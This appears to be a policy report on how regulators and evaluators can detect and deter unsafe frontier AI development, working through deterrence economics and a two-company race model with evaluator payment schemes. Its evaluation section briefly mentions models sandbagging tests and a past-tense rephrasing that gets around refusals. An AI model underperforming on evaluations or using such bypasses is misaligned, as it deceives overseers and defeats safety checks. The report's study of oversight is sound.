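# Regulators' capacity to evaluate frontier AI and deter unsafe development

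## What unsafe practice is, and when the risk of being caught deters it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but definitions differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it by danger, as highly capable models that could put public safety at severe risk. Few firms build frontier AI under either definition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten in the United States, with costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Most of the others are in China.

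Although there are few of these companies, they are hard to watch because they know far more about their models than anyone outside does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, developers keep to themselves much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during training and the model's results on internal tests. The leading companies also run more capable models internally than the ones they sell.

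Governments that want to close this gap need both regulators and evaluators. A regulator is the public authority that sets or enforces the rules. An evaluator tests models or audits companies' practices, and may be a government body, a private firm or a nonprofit. Together they try to find and discourage unsafe practice. Unsafe practice means developing, using or releasing a model without the precautions that its risks require, whether or not harm follows. The definition includes use because a model can do damage inside the company that built it, before any customer has seen it.

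### Why a company would skip precautions

A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a competitor that does not wait. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on third parties, so the company gets the benefit of speed but bears only part of the risk. Economists have modelled this for a decade. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and it treats competition as a familiar cause of underinvestment in safety.

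In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's reason for the change, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, adds that if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

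Anthropic may well be right about that. If so, one company's caution depends on the caution of its competitors, and a rule binding all of them could help. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

### What an evaluator looks for

"Evaluation" can mean testing a model for dangerous capabilities, looking for missing safeguards, or checking whether a company has followed its own procedures and those required by law. These tasks involve quite different work, and evaluators can make different mistakes in each.

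A dangerous capability is something the model can do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. Evaluators look for one by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. Finding one determines which precautions the company should take, but it doesn't show that the company has done anything wrong, since a company may properly train such a model and keep it secure. The typical error is to miss a capability the model has. The test may measure the wrong skill, or the model may perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging and which researchers have observed in experiments.

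A safeguard counts as missing if the model's risks call for it and it is absent or does not work. For example, a company may have trained its model to refuse harmful requests, but a user may get around the refusal by putting the request in the past tense. The standard way to look for missing safeguards is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model as an adversary would. A red team that finds no weakness has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or restricted access.

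Procedural failures are failures by the company and may leave no trace in the model. A company might skip tests it had promised, run them only after release, or have no one with authority read the results. An auditor checks for such failures using records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and compare their practice with their own policies, regulation and industry best practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should focus on the developer's procedures and activities as a whole, because some of what matters most, such as guarding algorithmic secrets or watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems, is not a property of any model.

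Company policies are an awkward standard, however, because companies can rewrite them. If Anthropic had continued training without adequate mitigations in January 2026, an auditor could have reported a broken pledge, but that pledge no longer applied from late February. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on company frameworks of this kind, and a legal duty is harder for a company to withdraw.

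### What evaluation takes

The capacity to evaluate has four parts. One is skilled people who understand AI testing, security and corporate governance as well as the particular danger. Governments have few such people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" on the government's side.

Evaluators also need test infrastructure and computing power. Many current models do better the longer they can compute on a problem, so an evaluator with only enough computing power for short runs may underestimate what a model can do.

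Evaluators also need access to both the models and the records of how the company built and managed them. The access listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

Finally, regulators need legal powers to demand that access and to act on what they find, and they often lack them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, covered the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that almost none of the government evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

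An evaluator's people, infrastructure and access determine how often it is right. Legal powers help it get access, and they also determine whether a company faces a penalty when it is caught. Deterrence means that companies choose safe practice because they expect unsafe practice to be detected and penalized, so it depends on both the evaluator's accuracy and the penalty.

### The deterrence condition

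The economics of law enforcement has a standard way to put the two together. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Applied to a company, the calculation needs four quantities:

- G, the gain from unsafe practice over safe practice, for example from an earlier release
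- F, the penalty
- q, the detection rate: the probability that an evaluator discovers unsafe practice when it is present
- f, the false alarm rate: the probability that an evaluator reports unsafe practice when there is none

Take the profit from safe practice as zero, so that G is whatever the company makes on top. Suppose too that the regulator imposes the penalty whenever the evaluator reports a violation, and that the company cares only about averages. Its expected payoffs are then:

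Unsafe practice: G − q × F

Safe practice: − f × F

The safe company's payoff is negative because the evaluator sometimes accuses it wrongly. The company complies when safe practice pays better, that is, when − f × F is greater than G − q × F. Moving the penalty terms to one side gives the condition:

(q − f) × F > G

Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the gain from cutting corners is 10 and the penalty is 20, in any unit of money. An evaluator with a detection rate of 0.6 and no false alarms deters the company, because 0.6 × 20 is 12, which is more than the gain. If the same evaluator raises a false alarm in one case out of five, the gap falls to 0.4. Since 0.4 × 20 is only 8, the company does better by cutting corners.

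| Detection rate q | False alarm rate f | Payoff if unsafe | Payoff if safe | The company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | safe |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −2 | −4 | unsafe |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | unsafe |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −6 | −4 | safe |
| 1 | 1 | −10 | −20 | unsafe |

The second and third rows show why false alarms weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do. When the detection rate drops from 0.6 to 0.4, unsafe practice becomes more attractive by 4. When the false alarm rate rises from 0 to 0.2, unsafe practice is as unattractive as before, but safe practice becomes worse by 4. The company chooses by comparing the two, so both changes shift its incentive toward unsafe practice by the same amount. In the last row, the evaluator catches every violator but deters nobody, because it also accuses everyone else.

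Polinsky and Shavell (2008) reach the same result in slightly more steps in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry that surveys the field. The authority picks someone up with probability p. It then wrongly clears a guilty party with probability a, or wrongly convicts an innocent one with probability c. So q is p × (1 − a), f is p × c, and the condition becomes p × (1 − a − c) × F > G. The two kinds of error enter the condition in the same way, a point they credit to Png (1986).

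An evaluator can always catch more violations by reporting on weaker evidence, but it will then accuse more innocent companies too, which can weaken deterrence. For example, if it goes from reporting 60% of violators and no innocent companies to reporting 80% of violators and 40% of innocent companies, it catches more violations, but the gap between the two rates narrows from 60 to 40 percentage points.

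False alarms, unlike missed violations, can also discourage companies from developing AI at all. In the second row of the table, the company loses money whatever it does, so it may reasonably decide to stay out of the business. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in desirable activities and lead them to take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. In AI, the result would be a form of overregulation, in which development slows where the risk is too small to justify the delay.

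### Why a larger penalty does not replace accuracy

Detecting offences costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker concluded that if offenders are neutral towards risk, society does best to lower the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine enough to keep the expected penalty the same, because this reduces spending on police. A regulator short of testers might find this attractive. In the example with false alarms, any penalty above 25 restores deterrence, even if the evaluator does not improve.

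Deterrence is harder when the evaluator is poor. If its detection rate is 0.3 and its false alarm rate is 0.2, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter a company that would gain 10 from unsafe practice. A company that develops safely can then expect to lose more than 20 to false alarms, over twice what it would have gained from unsafe practice. If the two rates are equal, no penalty deters unsafe practice, because safe and unsafe companies are equally likely to be penalized.

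Penalties are also limited. The AI laws of the European Union and California cap them, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the penalty is capped at 20 and a company gains 10 from unsafe practice, the gap between the two rates must exceed 0.5 to deter it. If the gain reaches 20, even a perfect evaluator cannot deter it.

The same limit is a reason against dispensing with evaluators and fining companies only after harm has occurred. Suppose an unsafe practice has a one in a hundred chance of causing 5 billion dollars of damage. A fine imposed only after the damage would have to be 5 billion to match it, while a fine on the practice itself would need to be only 50 million if detection were certain. Polinsky and Shavell give this as a reason to penalise dangerous acts directly when the parties have limited assets. But in most of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied,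 prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators have to wait for harm before they can enforce them.

Deterrence also depends on whether the company believes the regulator will impose the penalty, so F is the penalty the company expects. Governments may not dare to impose a large fine on a company they regard as a national asset, even if the law allows it. If the company in the example thinks there is a one-half chance that the regulator will follow through, a penalty of 20 counts as 10, and even a perfect evaluator only just fails to deter a gain of 10. Schwab and colleagues report the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcing the EU's AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile.

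People who deal with offenders have long held that the chance of detection matters more than the size of the punishment. Becker quotes one speaker who considered certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment", and cites estimates for seven felonies across American states that mostly support this view. His theory can explain this only if offenders like risk. Burglars may like risk, but it is unknown whether the board of an AI company does. The case for accuracy does not depend on the answer.

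In a race, G is probably not the fixed number we have assumed so far. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players facing a maximum of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. Players chose it more often when their opponent had just done so and, less consistently across the statistical models, when they had fallen behind.

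The findings about opponents and position come from exploratory analysis, and the game had no regulator, so they are weak evidence about fines. They do suggest that how much a company can gain by cutting corners depends on what its rival is doing. If so, a penalty that deters the leader may not deter the company behind it.

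## How accurate an evaluator must be: a model of two racing companies

In a race, both the gain from unsafe practice and the penalty for it depend on the rival, since a company that has to slow down loses ground. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two companies that race for a prize while an evaluator watches them. A revised version appeared in the Journal of Physics: Complexity (Bova et al., 2024). Both versions extend a race model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which had only a basic form of detection. The extended model can be used to calculate how often an evaluator must catch unsafe companies to make them change their behaviour.

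### The race and its payoffs

Two companies compete to be first with a new AI capability, and each develops it either safely or unsafely. The model uses these quantities:

- B, the prize for finishing first
- W, the time that safe development takes
- c, the cost of safety measures per unit of time
- s, the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, so that an unsafe company needs only W/s
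- p, the probability that no disaster follows from unsafe development (the risk of disaster is therefore 1 − p, and a disaster costs the company everything it has won)
- p_h and p_l, the detection rates of a high-quality and a low-quality evaluator
- φ (phi), the speed left to a company after the evaluator catches it, as a fraction of the safe speed

The regulator bars the caught company from the race if φ is 0 and makes it continue at the safe speed if φ is 1.

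Payoffs are averages per unit of time. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and safe development takes 100 months. A safe company that wins alone makes 100 a month before costs. An unsafe company with a speed advantage of 1.5 finishes in about 67 months and makes 150 a month if no disaster follows.

Companies can follow three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and safe only if the evaluator is good. The third strategy doesn't need separate payoffs, because a company that follows it behaves like an always-safe company when it faces a high-quality evaluator and like an always-unsafe one otherwise. In the table, q is the detection rate of the evaluator the companies face, either p_h or p_l.

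| Company | Rival | Company's payoff | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | B/2W − c | An even chance of the prize, less the cost of safety |
| safe | unsafe | q × 1/(1 + φ) × B/W − c | A chance of the prize only if the evaluator catches the rival |
| unsafe | safe | (1 − q) × p × s × B/W + q × φ/(1 + φ) × B/W | The whole prize, and sooner, if it escapes both detection and disaster; a reduced chance of the prize if caught |
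| unsafe | unsafe | (1 − q²) × p × s × B/2W | An even chance of an early prize, unless the evaluator catches both |

The fractions containing φ come from comparing the companies' speeds. A company held to half the safe speed moves at 0.5 while its rival moves at 1, so it wins one time in three. When the evaluator catches both companies, neither gets anything. Bova et al. adopt this simplification in a footnote.

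### The dilemma zone

Bova et al. illustrate the model with B/W = 100, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p = 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. Without an evaluator, q is 0 and the payoffs are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company safe | 49 | −1 |
| Company unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But they make 30 each if both are unsafe and 49 each if both are safe. This is the dilemma zone, where companies choose unsafe development although they would all gain if all were safe.

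Where the zone begins and ends depends on which strategy companies settle on. In the model, each company compares itself with another, tends to copy it if it is doing better, and very occasionally tries something new. In a large population of such companies, the strategy that spreads more easily is the one that earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy. We can find it by adding up each strategy's payoffs against both kinds of rival and comparing the totals. In the example, safe development totals 48 and unsafe development totals 90, so companies end up developing unsafely.

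The general boundaries follow in a few lines if we ignore c, which is small next to the prize. Safe development earns B/2W against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe development earns p × s × B/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Companies therefore choose safe development when

B/2W > 3 × p × s × B/2W, which simplifies to p < 1/(3s).

The companies do better as a group when both are safe if

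B/2W > p × s × B/2W, which simplifies to p < 1/s.

The dilemma zone lies between the two, where p is greater than 1/(3s) and less than 1/s. With s = 1.5, that means a p between 0.22 and 0.67, or a risk of disaster between 33% and 78%. At higher risks, companies are careful without being forced to be. At lower risks, haste benefits everyone in the model. Han and colleagues call this region the innovation zone and warn that regulation there would reduce welfare.

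Both versions of the evaluator paper reverse the two inequalities, so that society prefers safety when p is greater than 1/s. That cannot be right, since a higher p means less danger. Han and colleagues state the conditions in terms of the risk of disaster (it must exceed 1 − 1/s), and rewriting them in terms of p flips the sign. The printed payoff tables also omit s from the winnings of an unsafe company that races a safe one, though Han and colleagues include it. Without s, the lower boundary would be 1/(2 + s), which contradicts the 1/(3s) that Bova et al. give. The payoffs above restore it.

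### The detection rate at which companies change their minds

Now add an evaluator. Detection lowers what an unsafe company can expect, and it also raises what a safe company can expect against an unsafe rival, because the safe company can win if the evaluator catches the other one. With the example's numbers, the totals to compare are:

Safe: 48 + 100q/(1 + φ)

Unsafe: 60(1 − q) + 30(1 − q²) + 100qφ/(1 + φ)

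If the regulator bars caught companies, φ is 0 and the totals are equal when 30q² + 160q = 42, which gives a detection rate of about 0.25. The table shows this break-even rate for three penalties, and the rates at which safe development becomes the better choice for a company that knows what its rival is doing. These figures were calculated for this report and do not appear in the paper.

| Treatment of a caught company | Break-even rate | Rate needed if the rival is safe | Rate needed if the rival is unsafe |
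|---|---|---|---|
| Barred (φ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Held to half the safe speed (φ = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Held to the safe speed (φ = 1) | 0.55 | none is enough | 0.48 |

A regulator can therefore make up for a less accurate evaluator with harsher penalties. Catching three violators in ten is enough if the regulator removes them from the race, but not nearly enough if it only slows them down.

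Slowing violators to the speed of everyone else would not deter a company whose rival is safe, even if the evaluator caught more than the break-even rate of 0.55 in the last row. If the company also develops safely, it makes 49. If it cuts corners and isn't caught, it can expect 60. If it is caught, it returns to an even chance of the prize, worth 50, without having paid for safety measures, so it gains either way. Even if the regulator made it pay for those measures once caught, it would have lost nothing by trying. The break-even rate is 0.55 only because risk dominance also counts races against unsafe rivals, in which a safe company profits when the evaluator catches the other one.

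For the same reason, the middle row is the most useful of the three. Bova et al. consider an outright ban implausible. They point out that Microsoft faced legal action over anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets, and they think AI companies have similar legal strength. They prefer φ = 0.5, which they imagine as extra security checks and requirements that delay a company but leave it a fair chance of catching up.

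The exact figures depend on details that the paper leaves unclear. A caught company's chance of overtaking its rival is φ/(φ + s) in the main text but φ/(φ + 1) in the payoff table. Using the main text's formula lowers the break-even rate at half speed from 0.40 to 0.35. Leaving s out of the payoff instead, as the printed table does, lowers it to 0.27. An evaluator in this example therefore has to catch roughly three or four violators in ten, and the model doesn't support a more precise figure.

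### When more detection does harm

The example has a single level of risk, but a regulator won't know the risk in advance. It needs a detection rate that makes companies careful only when the danger is serious. Bova et al. varied both the risk and the speed advantage, and found that a detection rate of around 0.6 best aligns companies' choices with society's interest, if companies that are caught go at half the safe speed.

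The corrected payoffs give almost the same answer. Leaving out the small cost c again, the risk and the speed advantage enter only through the product p × s, which is what an undetected unsafe win is worth compared with a safe one. Society prefers safe development whenever that product is below 1. A detection rate of 0.61 puts the companies' own cut-off at 1 as well, whatever the speed advantage is. For s = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the companies' cut-off moves like this:

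| Detection rate | Companies develop safely if the risk of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.8 | any level, including zero |

Society's cut-off is 33%. An evaluator with a detection rate of 0.6 comes close to it, while one with a rate of 0.8 overshoots so far that companies go slowly even when unsafe development carries no risk. In that case, which Bova et al. call overregulation, each company makes 49 when it could have made 75.

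Overregulation also persists at a detection rate of 0.6. In the harmless case, companies still choose speed, but the evaluator still catches them. Each makes 48 on average instead of 75, partly because both companies get nothing in the model when the evaluator catches both. When Bova et al. modelled a government evaluator that always had the high detection rate, it eliminated unsafe development in the dilemma zone but greatly reduced welfare outside it. They therefore prefer private evaluators, whose effort depends on how the government pays them.

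A regulator with a very accurate evaluator could soften the penalty instead of making the evaluator less accurate. The companies' cut-off matches society's at a detection rate of 0.45 if the regulator bars violators, 0.61 if it holds them to half speed, and 0.73 if it holds them to the safe speed, though the last figure has the weakness described above. Because flaws in new technology are hard to find, Bova et al. recommend that regulators in practice aim for as high a detection rate as possible, and ease the restrictions on violators if the rate turns out to be very high.

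How seriously a regulator of frontier AI should take the danger of catching too many violators depends on who counts as "society", and the basic model counts only the two companies. Welfare is the sum of their payoffs, and a disaster does no harm beyond wiping out the winnings of the company that caused it. As an illustration, Bova et al. suppose that large language models carry a risk of disaster of around 50% and that skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast. The product p × s is then 2, so these cases fall mostly outside the dilemma zone and evaluators would mainly cause overregulation. The model treats a 50% risk of disaster as acceptable in exchange for that speed only because it leaves out harm to anyone outside the industry.

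In another version of the model, outsiders bear some of the harm. Once that harm reaches about 20% of the benefit of having the new capability as soon as possible, evaluation improves welfare much more, and higher detection rates become worthwhile. If the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern. For the dangers that usually motivate rules on frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons, most of the damage would fall on outsiders. The detection rate of 0.6 is therefore best read as right for risks that companies bear themselves and too low for other risks.

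### How much depends on the assumptions

Companies in the model see how good their evaluator is before they decide how careful to be. This is plausible where the two work closely together, because a company can observe how many people the evaluator sends, what they ask for and whether they understand the answers. As a result, a good evaluator deters only the companies it is assigned to. If companies instead knew only the proportion of good evaluators, that proportion would determine whether they developed safely. In the example with half speed, with a detection rate of 0.6 for good evaluators and zero for the rest, safe development would be the better choice for companies once about 63% of evaluators were good (again this report's calculation). Secrecy would then deter even companies with useless evaluators, but if the proportion were lower, it would stop good evaluators from deterring the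 companies they were assigned to.

The assumption that low-quality evaluators detect nothing matters less for the companies' choices, which depend on whether an evaluator's detection rate is above or below the break-even rate. In the example, rates of 0.3 and 0.5 would produce the same behaviour as rates of 0 and 0.6. The assumption does affect how much investment in evaluators can achieve, since the gains from encouraging better ones shrank when Bova et al. let low-quality evaluators catch some violators.

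The evaluators in the model never accuse a safe company. False alarms would do less damage here than in the simple deterrence condition, where they did as much as missed violations. If the evaluator also wrongly held one safe company in five to half speed, the break-even rate in the example would rise only from 0.40 to about 0.44. The rise is small because a false alarm against one company helps its rival, so when both are safe, each gains from the other's false alarms about as often as it suffers from its own. Fines bring no such offsetting gain, so a regulator that relies on them should expect false alarms to do more damage.

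A more doubtful assumption is that behaviour spreads by imitation among 50 companies, which meet two at a time. A company that compares itself with one making 50 more per unit of time copies it with a probability of about 73%. There are far fewer than 50 frontier developers, and with 10 companies Bova et al. found that behaviour became more random and evaluation less effective. They also concede that large companies may be more forward-looking than imitators. For forward-looking companies, the columns of the break-even table that give the best reply to a known rival are a better guide than risk dominance.

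The number of companies in each race matters even more. Han and colleagues extended their model to more than two companies and found that the dilemma zone grows. With five companies and a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk of disaster must exceed 94% before companies choose safety voluntarily, compared with 78% for two. Adding companies makes it more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins. A safe company can then win only if the evaluator catches every unsafe one. If we extend the break-even calculation to five companies, assuming that the evaluator catches or misses each one independently and the regulator bars those it catches, the break-even rate in the example rises from 0.25 to about 0.65. This probably matters more for frontier AI than any other change to the model, because the number of companies in that race is closer to five than to two.

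The model may also overstate how much fear of disaster restrains companies. With a speed advantage of 1.5, it predicts that companies will be careful on their own at a 90% risk but not at a 60% risk, which lies in the dilemma zone. Yet in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, which used the same speed advantage, players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%. The players were individuals in a short game, so this is only mild evidence against a model of companies. If fear does restrain companies less than the payoffs imply, evaluators would have more to do.

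All of these results also assume that the prize for coming first is much larger than anything a company can earn along the way. Han and colleagues also studied the opposite case, in which the prize is so distant that current sales matter more. Speed then hardly matters, and companies tend to be safe. The dilemma is reversed at some fairly low levels of risk, where companies are more careful than is good for them as a group and less monitoring improves welfare. So the case for an accurate evaluator is strongest if companies believe that a decisive lead is within reach, whether or not it is.

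Finally, nobody has measured how often evaluators of frontier AI detect violations. Bova et al. assumed a detection rate of 0.6 for their main results, but the true rate could be much lower. They suggest that a government could estimate it from the reliability of current audits in related sectors. If the rate proved very low, they doubt that more money would help much, because the task may be too hard for now. If evaluators deter unsafe practice, the rate will be even harder to measure, because there will be few incidents to show what evaluators would have missed.

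## How an evaluator must be paid to become accurate

To catch six violators in ten, an evaluator has to spend money on skilled staff and good tools. A public evaluator may do this because the law requires it and the legislature funds it. A private evaluator will do it only if it earns more by being accurate than it would save by spending less, so its detection rate depends on who pays it and for what.

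### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments create a market for oversight. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private evaluators whose methods achieve them. Every company must buy oversight from a licensed evaluator, but it may choose which one and switch. The evaluators work out the detailed requirements, monitor their customers and can fine them.

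A market for private oversight is meant to attract money and engineers that governments can't. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. A start-up that sells oversight could raise private capital, and safety researchers might leave AI companies to found one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on this idea, also predicts that competing private bodies will discover new ways of governing with the help of AI.

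Evaluators in this market should compete on price and convenience but not on leniency, because one that lowered its standards would lose its licence. Credit rating agencies show what can happen when nobody enforces such a threat. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers of the bonds they rated. American financial rules relied on the ratings, yet no authority supervised the agencies, and a congressional inquiry blamed them for the collapse of 2008. Clark and Hadfield also cite evidence that after errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

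Frontier AI is also a small market. Clark and Hadfield concede that two or three companies could hardly support several competing evaluators. They expect the government's job to become easier because it would oversee perhaps five or ten evaluators instead of a thousand companies. But the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so the government could have as many evaluators to oversee as there are companies.

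### Why a flat fee and a bounty both fail

In Bova et al.'s model of two racing companies, the evaluator moves first and chooses its quality, which the companies see before they decide how careful to be. Accuracy costs the evaluator 1 unit per company, so without government money a high-quality evaluator earns −1 and a low-quality one earns 0. In the main example, the high-quality evaluator has a detection rate of 0.6 and the low-quality one has a rate of 0, and the government has 1.2 units to spend per company.

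A flat fee of 1.2 would leave the good evaluator with 0.2 and the poor one with 1.2. The poor one would still be ahead by 1, so the fee gives evaluators no reason to invest. The government would like to pay only good evaluators, but in the model it cannot tell which ones are good.

The government could instead offer a bounty incentive, which pays an evaluator only when it catches unsafe practice. This looks efficient because better tools catch more violators and the government pays nothing unless the tools work. Bova et al. recommend a vigilant incentive, which pays an evaluator unless it has missed unsafe practice that is later found. The table shows what evaluators earn under each incentive.

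| How companies behave | Bounty: good evaluator | Bounty: poor evaluator | Vigilant: good evaluator | Vigilant: poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes companies in the dilemma zone that a good evaluator can deter. Under a bounty, the good evaluator has paid for tools that make these companies behave, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1, while the poor evaluator loses nothing. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the good evaluator would still never collect it.

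The bounty rewards an evaluator for being inaccurate if it still catches some violators. With a detection rate of 0.2, the inaccurate evaluator would earn 0.24 per company, because the companies it watches are unsafe and it occasionally catches one.

A bounty can encourage investment only while companies are unsafe whatever the evaluator does. In the example, it would have to exceed 1.67 for six catches in ten to cover the cost of accuracy. Evaluators would then buy better tools, but companies would notice and become careful, and the bounty income would stop. In the simulations, which used a bounty of 1.2, evaluators learned not to invest and companies in the dilemma zone remained unsafe. An evaluator that reports no problems would also falsely reassure the public.

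Bounties also give evaluators a reason to invent or exaggerate violations, especially when companies are careful and real violations are rare. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system has the same faults if it gives the highest ratings to evaluators that report the most violations. A legislature that judges a public evaluator by the number of cases it brings would make a similar mistake.

### Paying for vigilance

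Under a vigilant incentive, the good evaluator in the last row keeps its whole payment because its companies are safe. It earns 1.2 − 1, or 0.2. The poor evaluator fails to detect that its companies are unsafe, so the government takes its payment back. That leaves it with 0, so being accurate is now more profitable.

The minimum payment follows from comparing the two. Write r_h and r_l for what a high-quality and a low-quality evaluator earn before the government's payment, g for the payment and p_l for the poor evaluator's detection rate. The poor evaluator watches two unsafe companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both, which happens with probability p_l². Investing in quality is therefore better when

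r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

Collecting the terms with g on one side gives

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

If the poor evaluator catches nothing, the payment must exceed 1, the cost of accuracy. If it catches half of all violators, it keeps its payment a quarter of the time, so the payment must exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The second figure applies only where a detection rate of 0.5 fails to deter. In the race example, that rate fails to deter if violators may continue at the full safe speed, but it does deter if the regulator limits them to half that speed.

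Vigilant pay doesn't fully remove complacency. While evaluators are good, companies that are always safe behave exactly like companies that are safe only under a good evaluator, so companies can gradually drift from one strategy to the other. Once most companies are always safe, a poor evaluator misses nothing and earns 1.2, while a good one earns 0.2 (first row). Evaluators then cut back on evaluation, and unsafe practice returns. In the simulations, many evaluators in the dilemma zone were good at any given time, but never all of them.

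The payment scheme is also vulnerable to false alarms, which the model leaves out. An evaluator that reports every company never misses a violation, so it could keep its payment without buying any tools. To prevent this, the government would also have to withdraw payment when the evaluator raises a false alarm. False alarms are probably easier to discover than missed violations, because a wrongly accused company will protest, while a company whose violation was missed will keep quiet.

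Companies in the model can see an evaluator's quality but the government can't, which is also odd. If companies judge quality by how many staff an evaluator has and what questions those staff ask, officials could do the same and pay only evaluators that have made the investment. Bova et al. accept that governments may be able to tell evaluators apart in advance when good evaluation is very expensive. It probably is for frontier AI, so paying directly for staff and computing power could partly substitute for a vigilant incentive.

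### A private market or a government evaluator

The always-accurate government evaluator in the model deters more unsafe development than a market with vigilant pay, but it also causes far more overregulation. The market overregulates less because, where companies stay unsafe even under a good evaluator (the middle row of the table), that evaluator usually misses at least one of the two companies and loses its payment. It earns −0.57, while a poor evaluator earns 0, so evaluators stop investing in accuracy. Bova et al. regard this as a failsafe, since in their main example the companies that can't be deterred are mostly those society would want to go fast.

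The failsafe works only within a range of payments. Above 2.78, a good evaluator earns more than a poor one even when companies are always unsafe, because 0.36 times the payment exceeds the cost of accuracy. Evaluators would keep investing everywhere, as the government does. The range narrows as evaluators improve. With a detection rate of 0.9, the upper limit falls to 1.23, barely above the payment in the example.

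This approach also requires that what evaluators can deter happens to match what society wants deterred. The two roughly match at a detection rate of 0.6. At 0.8, evaluators also deter rushing that does no harm, so good evaluators would be paid for that too, and the market would overregulate much as the government does.

The failsafe may work backwards when the danger falls on outsiders. In the illustration where unsafe development is four times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster, a detection rate of 0.6 does not deter companies. Evaluators would therefore not invest in accuracy, and nobody competent would be monitoring the industry despite that risk. Bova et al. do recommend larger payments when much of the harm falls on others.

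The government in this comparison overregulates because it cannot reduce its effort in the model. A real government could send testers only where it thought the danger was serious, and real public evaluators often regulate too little. Clark and Hadfield describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers, including Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. An official inquiry found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work, had reviewed only nine of them in fiscal year 2014. The comparison is therefore better evidence for evaluators that can reduce their effort when they aren't needed than for private ownership.

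### Who finds what the evaluator missed

A vigilant incentive works only if somebody discovers what the evaluator missed, and in the model the government always does. Bova et al. acknowledge that this requires a public body able to monitor companies independently, and they present the market as a complement to government capacity.

We can work out how much capacity this requires by adding to the formula the probability d that the government finds out when an evaluator has missed something. An evaluator that catches nothing now loses its payment g with probability d, so its expected loss is d × g, and g must exceed 1/d.

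| Chance that the government discovers a miss | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |

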